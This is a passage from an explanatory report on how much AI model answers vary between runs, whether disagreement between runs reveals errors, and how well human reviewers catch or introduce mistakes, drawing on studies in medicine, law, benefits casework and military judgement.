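Newer models weren't clearly steadier. In a later round with the same 50 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed band on 28 percent of them, Claude Opus 5.5 on 38 percent and Grok 4.7 on 40 percent. Opus 5.5 changed band more often than Opus 5, but with only 50 tasks the difference could be chance. On Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, Opus 5.5 was steadier than Opus 5, but between 27 and 42 percent of the tasks still changed between pass and fail, depending on the model.

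Measurements of variation can differ considerably between sets of repeats. Sonnet 4.6's 46 percent came from one set. In a separate set covering 87 tasks, including the same 50, only 25 percent changed band. Sediqin and colleagues report both figures, and a buyer should be wary of any single number for a model's stability.

In the 87-task set, most of the variation came from a minority of tasks. The median task's score had a standard deviation of 0.007 on a scale from zero to one, compared with 0.35 among the tasks that changed band. Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time, and a single run would not have shown which 12.

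### Medicine

Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI “Drift” and “Nondeterminism” Inconsistencies Are Important Considerations in Healthcare Applications* describes an early medical study that separated run-to-run variation from drift. Samuel Aronson and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could help geneticists judge if a genetic variant was harmful. They asked it whether each of 72 scientific articles contained relevant evidence and, if so, which way the evidence pointed, then compared its answers with those of expert geneticists.

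GPT-4 did fairly well, but its results changed when the researchers repeated the test. They found both variation between runs, which they call nondeterminism, and drift, or change over time. To tell the two apart, a tester needs several runs close together and several more at a later date, because a difference between one run in March and one in June could be due to an update or to chance.

The study's main warning is that a developer who runs the test set only once might get a good result by chance and put the tool into clinical use because of it.

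GPT-4 is long out of date, but a similar task that Sediqin and colleagues repeated suggests that the problem persists. GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on its original run at annotating a clinical genetic variant, then scored one, one, zero, one and zero on five further runs. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, got full marks all five times on an options-pricing task. Two tasks with different models are only anecdotal evidence, but a laboratory that had seen only the first genetics result would have overestimated the model's reliability.

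### Judging research findings

Researchers led by Mesut Cicek of Washington State University asked ChatGPT whether research had found each of 719 hypotheses from business journals true or false. They submitted each hypothesis ten times with the same prompt, according to Petrova (2026) in *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts*. They ran the test in mid-2024 and repeated it with a newer version of ChatGPT in mid-2025.

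Accuracy rose from 76.5 to 80 percent between the two tests. Guessing would get half the answers right, and adjusting for that lowers the 2025 figure to about 60 percent. In 2025, all ten answers agreed for 73 percent of the hypotheses. Each of the other 27 percent got at least one wrong answer, since a hypothesis can't be both true and false.

ChatGPT's variation must have been concentrated in certain hypotheses, much as it was in the professional tasks. If ChatGPT had a 3 percent chance of departing from its usual answer on any run, whatever the hypothesis, it would have given ten identical answers about 74 percent of the time, which is close to the real figure. But it would almost never have split evenly, and Cicek said there were several cases of "five true, five false".

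Agreement between runs often did not mean that the answer was right. In 2025 ChatGPT correctly identified only 16.4 percent of the hypotheses that the research had failed to support, because it strongly tended to answer "true". Petrova notes that the test simplifies by treating each published finding as either right or wrong. Current models may do considerably better.

### Legal questions

A model's answers to the same legal question can contradict each other. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 questions based on real cases. Each gave the facts and the arguments of two parties, and the model had to decide which party should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each sometimes picked different winners when given exactly the same question, even at temperature zero.

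All three models are now obsolete, and the questions were deliberately hard. In a close case, runs may split partly because both sides have good arguments. It still isn't acceptable for a lawyer to rely on one run. A client who is told she should win deserves to know that the same software might have given the opposite answer on the same facts.

Other studies have also found instability in legal interpretation, but they didn't all measure the same thing. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which is about using language models to find the ordinary meaning of words in legal texts, notes that earlier studies differ in empirical scope and that one took an adversarial approach. An adversarial test can show that a model can be made to change its answer, but not how often the answer changes when nobody is trying to change it. The paper also warns that even a model's stable reading of a word might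 not match what ordinary people understand by it.

### When only the wording changes

Much of the variation between runs is harmless. GPT-4o's answers to the logic puzzles, for example, often differed in wording but almost never in the option chosen. Thinkingbox does not count such differences because it checks the final state of the database. One run may ask for the customer's email address first and another may look up the order first, but both pass if they end with the right refund.

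For written work such as code, it is harder to tell whether a difference matters. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, had four Claude models write short programs from 26 prompts and then repair the security weaknesses in them, ten times for each of two repair methods. The code could differ on every run, so Surikov compared the verdicts of two security scanners, which rated each repaired program as pass, partial or fail.

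In Surikov's results, about 81 percent of the runs for a prompt gave its most common verdict, on average. The lowest possible score is 40 percent, because with three possible verdicts and ten runs, the most common verdict always covers at least four runs. Depending on the model and the method, only 4 to 11 of the 26 prompts got the same verdict all ten times. A seller would naturally quote the 81 percent figure, which makes the same results look more stable.

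Advice in a military crisis would be even harder to score, because there is no answer key and so no way to calculate pass^k. A tester would have to identify the action each answer recommends and measure how often those actions agree. Counting shared words could give the wrong result. Two answers with hardly a sentence in common might both recommend waiting for more intelligence, while two others might be nearly identical until the last line, where one recommends a blockade and the other a strike.

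### Where variation is greatest

If a model is right with probability p, the chance that one of two runs is right and the other wrong is 2p(1 − p). That is 2 percent when the model is right 99 percent of the time, 18 percent when it is right 90 percent of the time, and 50 percent when it is right half the time. Correctness therefore varies most on tasks at the edge of what a model can do, and little on tasks it almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

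A single figure for how much AI answers vary would be meaningless. Models tend to be fairly consistent when they sort text into categories. When GPT-4o sorted parliamentary questions by topic in five runs with the same setup, about 5 percent changed category. Kimi K3, however, had mixed results on 80 percent of the Thinkingbox tasks. An office can't tell from either number how much answers about its own claims would vary, so it has to run a sample of them several times. A human caseworker may also judge the same claim differently on different occasions.

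Choosing the model with the lowest variation would be a mistake, though. MiniMax-M2.5 was the most stable model that Li and colleagues tested, because it failed 504 of the 507 tasks on all 20 runs.

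## Does disagreement between runs show where the errors are?

An office that knows its model's answers vary can run the model several times on each case, accept the answer if all the runs agree, and send the case to a person if they don't. If the caseworker ran the model three times on the claim, she would get at least one refusal and at least one recommendation to pay 63 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³), and she would then know that the model's answer varied.

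Review routing decides which outputs go to a person, and one way to do it is to send those that differ between runs. This finds some errors, because wrong answers tend to vary more than right ones. But it can't find stable errors, which the model repeats in every run. For some models, these are most of the errors.

### A thousand cases

Suppose a model decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases. It is always right on 800 of them, always wrong on 100, and wrong half the time on the other 100. One run per case gives 150 expected errors, 100 from the cases it always gets wrong and 50 from the cases it gets wrong half the time.

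Now the office runs every case three times and sends each disagreement to a reviewer who never makes a mistake. Only the 100 unstable cases can produce a disagreement. Three runs on one of these cases agree a quarter of the time, as three coin tosses do, so on average 75 cases reach the reviewer. The other 25 get the same answer all three times, and half of those answers are wrong. These 12.5 errors and the 100 in the stable cases remain, for a total of 112.5, or three-quarters of the original number.

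| Runs per case | Cases sent to the reviewer | Errors left | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 150 | 15.0% |
| 3 | 75 | 112.5 | 12.2% |
| 5 | 93.8 | 103.1 | 11.4% |
| 10 | 99.8 | 100.1 | 11.1% |

Adding more runs reveals nearly all the unstable cases but none of the 100 stable errors. Agreement among three runs also lowers the chance that an answer is wrong only slightly, from 15 percent for a single run to 12 percent.

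The rule makes good use of the reviewer's time, since half of the 75 cases she sees would have gone out wrong after a single run. It would do much better with a different mix of errors. If only 10 cases were always wrong and 890 always right, three runs would cut the errors from 60 to 22.5. An office therefore needs to know how many of its model's errors are stable, and it can't learn this by rerunning the model.

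### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Two answers can mean the same thing in different words, so *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) proposes grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. If the question is what the capital of France is, "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in the same group.

The method has three steps. The model first generates several answers, ten in most of the experiments. Another language model then compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Finally, a formula measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

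SE = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of an answer with meaning c, and the sum runs over all the groups. The full version calculates P(c) from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group, for services that don't provide token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that it worked about as well.

If all ten runs on the caseworker's claim recommended refusal, the semantic entropy would be zero. A five-to-five split would give 1 bit, and the seven-to-three split gives 0.88. Entropy can exceed 1 bit when the answers fall into more than two groups. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small model answered a multiple-choice question five times with D, A, B, D and C, which gives 1.92 bits. This was above the system's threshold of 1.34, so the system sent the question to a larger model,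 which correctly answered B. The small model's token probabilities did not indicate a problem, because they showed near-certainty about D.

Grouping answers by meaning requires judgement. Farquhar and colleagues describe a false alarm in which the software treated "October 1, 1998" and "1998" as different meanings when both gave the launch date of a television service. A benefits office would have to decide whether two refusals count as the same answer when one is based on the claimant's income and the other on her savings. They count as the same for deciding whether to pay her, but not for writing the letter that explains the refusal.

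Farquhar and colleagues tested the method using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of tasks and models, though the models are now obsolete. Measuring variation without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70.

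Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a different one. They said the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. The clinical review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* nevertheless calls it "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows", though as one of several layers of protection. A hospital that relied on it alone would miss every error the model makes consistently.

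### What later tests found

Tan, Sun and colleagues measured this gap in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They called an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. With a small Llama model on a science quiz, semantic entropy scored 0.88 at picking out errors that varied and 0.46 at picking out self-consistent ones. The low score follows largely from the definition, because there is no spread to measure when every sample agrees.

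Tan and colleagues found that larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between runs than smaller ones did, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer. If that holds for current models, disagreement will reveal a shrinking share of the errors that remain.

Semantic entropy is particularly weak at detecting common misconceptions. It scored only 0.58 when *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on questions that people often get wrong. As with the riddle about the surgeon, these mistakes probably come from the training text.

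A good score can also be misleading. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, used semantic entropy to decide when a small model should hand a question to a larger one. On school mathematics problems it identified the small model's mistakes well, with an AUROC of 0.87. It also appeared to work on a set of artificial sums, but a rule that only counted the digits and operations in each question did just as well without using a model. A benefits office should make the same comparison. If sending every claim from a self-employed person to a caseworker catches as many errors as running the model ten times, the extra runs waste money.

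Pishehvar and colleagues also found that repeated sampling can cost more than it saves. If the smaller model answers each question ten times and one question in ten goes to the larger model, the scheme is cheaper than always using the larger model only if the larger model costs more than 11 times as much per answer as the smaller one. This matters less when the alternative is a person, because half an hour of a person's time costs far more than a few runs.

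### Agents that disagree with themselves

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps using tools such as a search engine, so a tester can compare its steps across runs as well as its final answers. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 questions that required combining facts from different documents. Each model answered every question ten times, for 8,000 runs in all. At each step, the model could search for a document, open one or give its final answer.

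Mehta counted the different sequences of actions that each model used on a question over ten runs. When a model used one or two sequences, 82 to 87 percent of its answers were right, depending on the model. When it used four or more, 41 to 65 percent were right. Part of this gap exists because hard questions cause both variation and errors. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link between variation and errors remained for three of the models but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because that model was both consistent and right on most questions.

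A simple routing rule worked well for three of the four models. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed, accuracy rose from 74–82 percent to about 88 percent on the 54–62 percent of questions where they did. With Gemini 3 Pro, the same rule held back more than a third of the questions and raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, so an office can't assume that the rule will work with its own model.

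Mehta had three of the models rate their own confidence from 0 to 100. These ratings predicted failure about as well as a coin toss (AUROC between 0.48 and 0.55), much worse than disagreement between runs did on the same questions (between 0.65 and 0.74).

On the 36 hardest questions, consistent answers were also more often right than inconsistent ones, but only with more lenient scoring. Under the original scoring, three of the models had fewer right answers on the questions they handled consistently than on those they handled inconsistently. The scoring software marked 52 of the 61 cases in which a model was consistent on a hard question as wrong, but about 30 percent of those 52 were right answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul".

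Some errors were still stable across runs. If 70 percent of the 52 were truly wrong, the models were wrong in roughly 36 of the 61 consistent cases, or about 60 percent. When a question is beyond the model, a consistent answer is slightly more likely to be right than an inconsistent one, but it is still more likely to be wrong than right.

Each of the four models was consistently wrong on between 5.5 and 10 percent of the 200 questions. These questions accounted for 61 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors but only 25 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's. Claude was the most accurate and consistent model, but its errors were the hardest to find by rerunning.

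### Which differences matter

Two runs of an agent almost always differ, so flagging every difference would send almost everything to a human reviewer. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, looked for the differences that are associated with failure. Six models each attempted 19 simulated office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. One task was to look up Alice's email address and tell her that a meeting had moved to 3pm.

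When a model used much the same tools in the same order each time, 90.2 percent of runs succeeded, compared with 61.2 percent when the order varied more. Differences in the details passed to each tool, such as search terms or date formats, had no significant link with success. The final messages matched word for word less than 5 percent of the time, so comparing their text would have been useless as a warning of errors.

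For the caseworker, this suggests checking whether every run opened the payslips and looked up the income rule, rather than whether the letters sound alike. The evidence is not very strong, though, because Yagubyan marked a run as wrong if it skipped a required tool, which makes the link between tools and success partly true by definition. Four of the 19 tasks were also deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow."

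Yagubyan also proposes a shorter check that compares only the first two tool calls with a reference run, because 60 percent of the differences first appear there. Mehta's results cast doubt on this check, since agreement at the second step predicted a correct final answer hardly better than chance (AUROC 0.49 to 0.60). Runs may differ early in harmless ways, or agree early and still all end up wrong.

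### Unanimous and wrong

How useful a unanimous answer is depends heavily on the task. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four systems on legal documents and collected twelve answers to each question. When all twelve agreed, they were right between 80 and 92 percent of the time, depending on the system. A law firm might accept 92 percent accuracy for a first sift of documents but surely not for advice to a client.

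On harder questions, agreement between runs can be a very weak sign that an answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 runs per question. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48 percent of the time overall and 52 percent of the time when at least 80 percent of the runs agreed. The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model version, but Ding found the same pattern in a smaller test with fixed versions. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but an exploratory check on three Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 also found strong agreement on wrong answers.

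*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested small models on 200 medical exam questions, each asked in five styles of prompt. One model, Gemma 2, chose the same wrong option in all five styles on 77 questions. It was the most consistent model in the study and the least accurate. A doctor who rephrased one of those questions to check the answer would have got the same wrong answer again and become more confident in it.

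Models can repeat the same error across runs even when the task has an explicit rule. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked three models to pick out the genes that met a stated statistical threshold. The models returned nearly identical lists on every run, but some of these lists had no genes in common with the correct one.

The share of errors that are stable varies a great deal between studies. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token, and found that only 13 percent of errors were stable. Nearly all of those were the same in all 20 runs. The definitions differ, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Mehta's 25 and 61 percent, but an office still shouldn't rely on a figure from someone else's model and task.

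Reasoning may make stable errors more common relative to other errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested each of two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else about the model. On 500 mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model matched was 38 percent without reasoning and 51 percent with it. The chance rose for both models on all five tests. Reasoning was still worthwhile because it also made errors rarer.

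*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) inserted misleading passages into an economics exam. Models without reasoning then gave more consistent answers across runs, and models that reason by default gave less consistent ones, but both changes were small. Reasoning may therefore help reveal errors caused by a misleading document while hiding others.

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer across runs, Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave that answer too only 9.6 percent of the time. Adding one run from another developer's model might therefore expose more of these stable errors than adding ten from the original model. But Ding found that the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, so a second model's errors aren't fully independent of the first's.

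Comparing two models' answers also can't help when the office supplies wrong or incomplete information. If the standing instructions give last year's income limit, or the latest payslip is missing from the file, both models will probably reach the same wrong answer.

### Twelve hundred parliamentary questions

Yorke's study, which used GPT-4o to sort questions to the UK Prime Minister by topic, also tested whether disagreement between runs is a sign of error, along with a review rule. The sample of 1,200 came from 9,061 questions, asked between 1997 and 2008, that human coders had already labelled. It included 60 questions from each of 19 topics and fewer from two rare ones.

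In the default configuration, GPT-4o received full descriptions of the 21 topics, a rule for choosing between them and six worked examples, with the temperature set to zero. Seven alternative configurations each changed a choice that another office might reasonably have made differently. One left out the examples, another asked for reasoning before the label, and a third stated the historical period.

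On average, any two of the five unchanged reruns disagreed on only 2.78 percent of the labels. The eight configurations gave differing labels on 24.3 percent of the questions. They were about equally accurate overall, each agreeing with the human coders on between 68.2 and 70.3 percent of the questions. But for 17.9 percent of the questions, whether the model matched the human label depended on which configuration the office chose.

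Disagreement between configurations was a useful sign of error. On the 908 questions where all eight configurations agreed, their answers matched the human coders 79.0 percent of the time. The default configuration matched them on 69.6 percent of the full set, so it must have matched them on only about 40 percent of the 291 disputed questions.

But on 191 questions, every run gave the same label and that label contradicted the human coding, so a person reviewing only the questions on which runs disagreed would have missed them. The default configuration disagreed with the coders on about 364 questions in all, and such a review would have reached slightly fewer than half of these.

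The rise from 69.6 to 79.0 percent is also a reason for caution about published accuracy figures. No labels changed, and the score rose only because Yorke had removed the difficult questions, including half of those about public lands. The model did very badly on that topic, where 440 of the 480 labels from the eight configurations contradicted the coders. An organisation that quotes accuracy only for the cases its tool "decided" should also say how many cases it left out and what kind they were.

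The choice of configuration could change the overall conclusion. All eight configurations put the same five topics at the top, but three ranked international affairs above government operations and five ranked it below. The order stayed the same across reruns with an unchanged configuration. A reviewer who checked labels one at a time would have had no reason to notice that the ranking depended on the configuration.

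### A review rule that depended on the prompt

Running a model several times costs money, so an office might prefer a confidence score from a single run. Yorke tried this by flagging for human review any output with a score below 0.99. The score was the probability that the model gave to the most likely topic code at one point in its output.

The rule flagged between 0.9 percent and 41.0 percent of outputs, depending on the configuration. With the default configuration, it flagged 36.0 percent, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6 percent. By these figures, about two-thirds of the errors were among the flagged outputs. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning first, the rule flagged only about 11 of the 1,200 outputs and missed roughly 370 errors. The model was about equally accurate in both cases, so a manager who saw the review queue shrink from 432 cases to 11 might well conclude,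 wrongly, that the tool had improved.

This result shows that a review rule can stop working when someone edits the prompt, even if the threshold stays the same. It doesn't show that reasoning makes a model overconfident, mainly because of how the software extracted the score. When the model wrote its reasoning before the label, the software could take the probability from a point before the final answer, so the score may not have measured confidence in that answer. Even with the default prompt, nobody had checked that a score of 0.99 meant a 99 percent chance of being right.

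The experiment is also limited to one task and one old model. Yorke lost the raw outputs when a cloud environment was deleted, so only eight of the original 17 configurations had the data needed for the analysis. Drift between the main experiment and the later reruns may explain some of the apparent effect of configuration. No human reviewers took part, so the results show which cases a reviewer would have received but not what she would have done with them.

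### Checking some of the unanimous answers

Since disagreement can't reveal stable errors, an office also needs to check some of the cases where the model agrees with itself. A workable routing rule for the benefits office would be:

1. Run the model three times on each claim and compare the recommendations and the facts they rely on, ignoring differences in wording.
2. Send every claim with a disagreement to a caseworker.
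3. Pick a random sample of the unanimous claims and have a caseworker decide each one from the file before she sees the model's answer.
4. When the sample turns up an error, search for other claims with the same feature and reopen them.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar procedure in an audit of 1,507 tasks from a cybersecurity test. Language models labelled possible faults in the tasks over two rounds, and experts settled the 107 disagreements. Reviewers who had not seen the earlier labels then checked 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which the rounds had agreed, and changed the labels of two.

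Two out of 90 is 2.2 percent, but the reviewers had deliberately checked more of the tasks labelled as faulty. The audit's adjusted estimate was that 0.85 percent of the agreed labels, or about 12, were wrong. According to the audit, this is not an upper limit, because a category with no errors in the sample may still contain some. Even if 90 random checks had found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3 percent.

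Sampling some groups more heavily makes sense in a benefits office too, since a wrong refusal can leave someone without money for food. The office must then adjust its estimate in the same way, and it should examine the results separately for different kinds of claimant. Mehta warns that a filter based on disagreement may hold back unusual cases more often, so people who write in a minority language, for example, could wait longer. The office should also repeat the checks whenever someone changes the prompt or the provider updates the model.

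In the thousand-case example, randomly checking 90 of the 925 unanimous answers would find about 11 errors. Correcting only those would leave about 102. But the office would learn from the sample that roughly one accepted answer in eight was wrong, which it had no other way of knowing. If several of the 11 errors came from misreading the same income rule, the office could also fix the prompt and remove many of the remaining errors.

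The combined rule also finds more errors than random checking alone. A perfect reviewer would find about 25 errors in 165 randomly chosen cases with one run each, and about 48 if the 165 cases were made up of 75 disagreements and 90 random checks. Real reviewers would find fewer because they sometimes approve wrong answers.

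## Do reviewers catch a model's errors?

Reviewers catch some of a model's errors and miss many others. They also change some answers that were right, so review makes decisions more accurate only if they correct more errors than they introduce. This tends to become less likely as the model improves.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a model gets a share e of its cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share d of those errors and spoils a share f of the right answers by changing them to wrong ones. The share of wrong decisions after review is:

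e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The errors left after review are the ones the reviewer misses plus the ones she introduces. For example, a caseworker might correct 40 percent of a model's errors but change 2 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. If the model is wrong on 10 percent of claims, her review lowers the error rate to 7.8 percent. If the model is wrong on 1 percent, the same review raises the error rate to 2.6 percent, because there are 99 right answers for every wrong one.

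Review lowers the error rate only when d/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. This caseworker's d/f is 20.

| Model's error rate | Error rate after her review | d/f needed to break even |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 13.6% | 4 |
| 10% | 7.8% | 9 |
| 5% | 4.9% | 19 |
| 2% | 3.2% | 49 |
| 1% | 2.6% | 99 |

She breaks even when the model's error rate is about 4.8 percent, or f/(d + f). Below that, the office would make fewer mistakes if she approved everything. For her review to help with a model that errs 1 percent of the time, she would have to spoil fewer than about one right answer in 250 while still correcting 40 percent of the errors.

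The test is easier to pass if the reviewer sees only selected cases. In the earlier example of a thousand cases, a single run would have given the wrong answer in half of those on which three runs disagreed. At that error rate, a reviewer helps as long as d is greater than f. An office whose reviewer does harm when she checks every claim might therefore benefit from having her check only those on which the runs disagree.

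The formula treats all mistakes as equally harmful, though they aren't. If the errors a reviewer corrects are on average ten times as harmful as the ones she introduces, the ratio she needs at a 1 percent error rate falls from 99 to 9.9. The formula also leaves out reasons for human review other than catching errors. A claimant may be owed a human decision, or a person who is accountable for it, even if that person adds a few mistakes.

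A reviewer who comes to trust a good model will probably change fewer of its answers, right or wrong, which lowers both d and f. If d fell to 10 percent and f to 0.1 percent, reviewing the model with a 1 percent error rate would leave that rate almost unchanged, so the office would be paying for review that did no harm but had almost no benefit.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion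 was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. No real AI produced the suggestions, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how a working product performs.

Experience helped in that study, but software may also harm skilled readers' performance more. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites research by Povyakalo and colleagues on older software that prompts mammogram readers. The software raised the cancer detection rate of the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered that of the six most discriminating by 14.5, a difference that a single average for the whole department would have hidden.

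Language models produce the same effect. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. Its suggestions were error-free for one group and contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for the other. About 70 percent of the participants consulted it, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

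Reviewers can catch some of the errors they would otherwise miss. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of the six cases. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, averaged from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be quite small.

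How the model presents its answer may matter as much as who reads it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis gave the same answer 25 to 31 percent of the time, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning gave it 30 percent of the time. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave the model's wrong first choice 63 to 80 percent of the time.

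So most radiologists in the first two groups resisted a wrong diagnosis. But a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with a different wrong one, and d includes only the cases where she ends up right. Overall, the group that saw the reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without help. The other two formats did not improve accuracy significantly.

A doctor who makes the same error as a model may not have copied it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, physicians gave a matching diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time if they could see the suggestion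 and 38.8 percent of the time if they couldn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

The 38.8 percent figure is more relevant to designing a review process, because it suggests that doctor and model often make the same mistake on the same case without influencing each other. But the assistant heard only the physician's questions and the patient's answers, so if the physician forgot to ask about a symptom, both lacked the same fact. A caseworker and a model that read the same incomplete file would be in a similar position.

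All of these trials had far more errors than a good tool would produce. The model was wrong in 20 to 35 percent of Spitzer's cases, depending on the format. In the other trials, researchers planted errors in 30 percent of the later mammograms and in half of the ChatGPT-5.1 cases. Researchers need frequent errors to get enough data, but a reviewer who sees one wrong answer in three has more reason and more opportunity to become suspicious than one who sees one in a hundred. People may well therefore catch a smaller share of errors in routine work than in these trials.

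### People who reject good advice

The other half of the formula, f, gets less attention. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which a model checked clinicians' records and raised a red alert when it classed something as incorrect or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these outputs and rated 92 percent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 percent of the encounters, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in the rest. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 71.6 percent. These figures show people with the final say often using it badly, but they don't give a value for f, because the model was checking the person, which reverses the caseworker's situation.

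In a military experiment, participants ignored correct advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile, then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers looked at the easier rounds in which an AI recommendation contradicted the participant's first answer.

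Members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 percent of these trials, and cadets did so in 3.9 percent. In both groups, participants kept a wrong answer despite a right recommendation in about 45 percent of trials. That percentage is out of all trials, including those with wrong advice, so they must have rejected a larger share of the right advice.

Cadets may have done better partly because they were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the public, though the difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The two surveys also took place three years apart, and no lives depended on the answers. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that sticking with a first answer could reflect confidence in oneself rather than distrust of the machine. As an example of the real danger, they cite the USS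 Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### Is the pair better than either alone?

Individual trials are small, so pooling them helps. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, a medium-sized gain, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35.

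The second comparison uses only 171 results, because most of the experiments did not measure the AI alone. Without the outliers, the difference shrinks to −0.20. AI agents searched for studies and extracted the numbers, with only small human checks. Even so, the pattern closely matches the same team's earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which covered mostly older kinds of AI and almost entirely different studies.

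In the older data, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when the person was better than the AI, the pair beat the person working alone by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the pair fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. The formula predicts this pattern. A person who is worse than the model at the task has trouble telling its errors from its right answers, and most of its answers are right. The comparison doesn't prove that relative skill is the cause, since the experiments differed in other ways too, and many involved working with an AI instead of approving its finished answer.

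In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors predicted in the medical journal JAMA that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors, having doctors correct it will probably make care worse, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Two of the four have business interests in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. These interests don't make their reasoning wrong, but the four acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and average scores reveal little about rare fatal errors.

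Pooled results for doctors working with language models are still too limited to settle the question. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies but could pool only two for diagnostic accuracy. The best estimate was a 59 percent rise in accuracy, with a confidence interval from a twelvefold fall to a thirty-twofold rise.

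### Why reviewers trust too much

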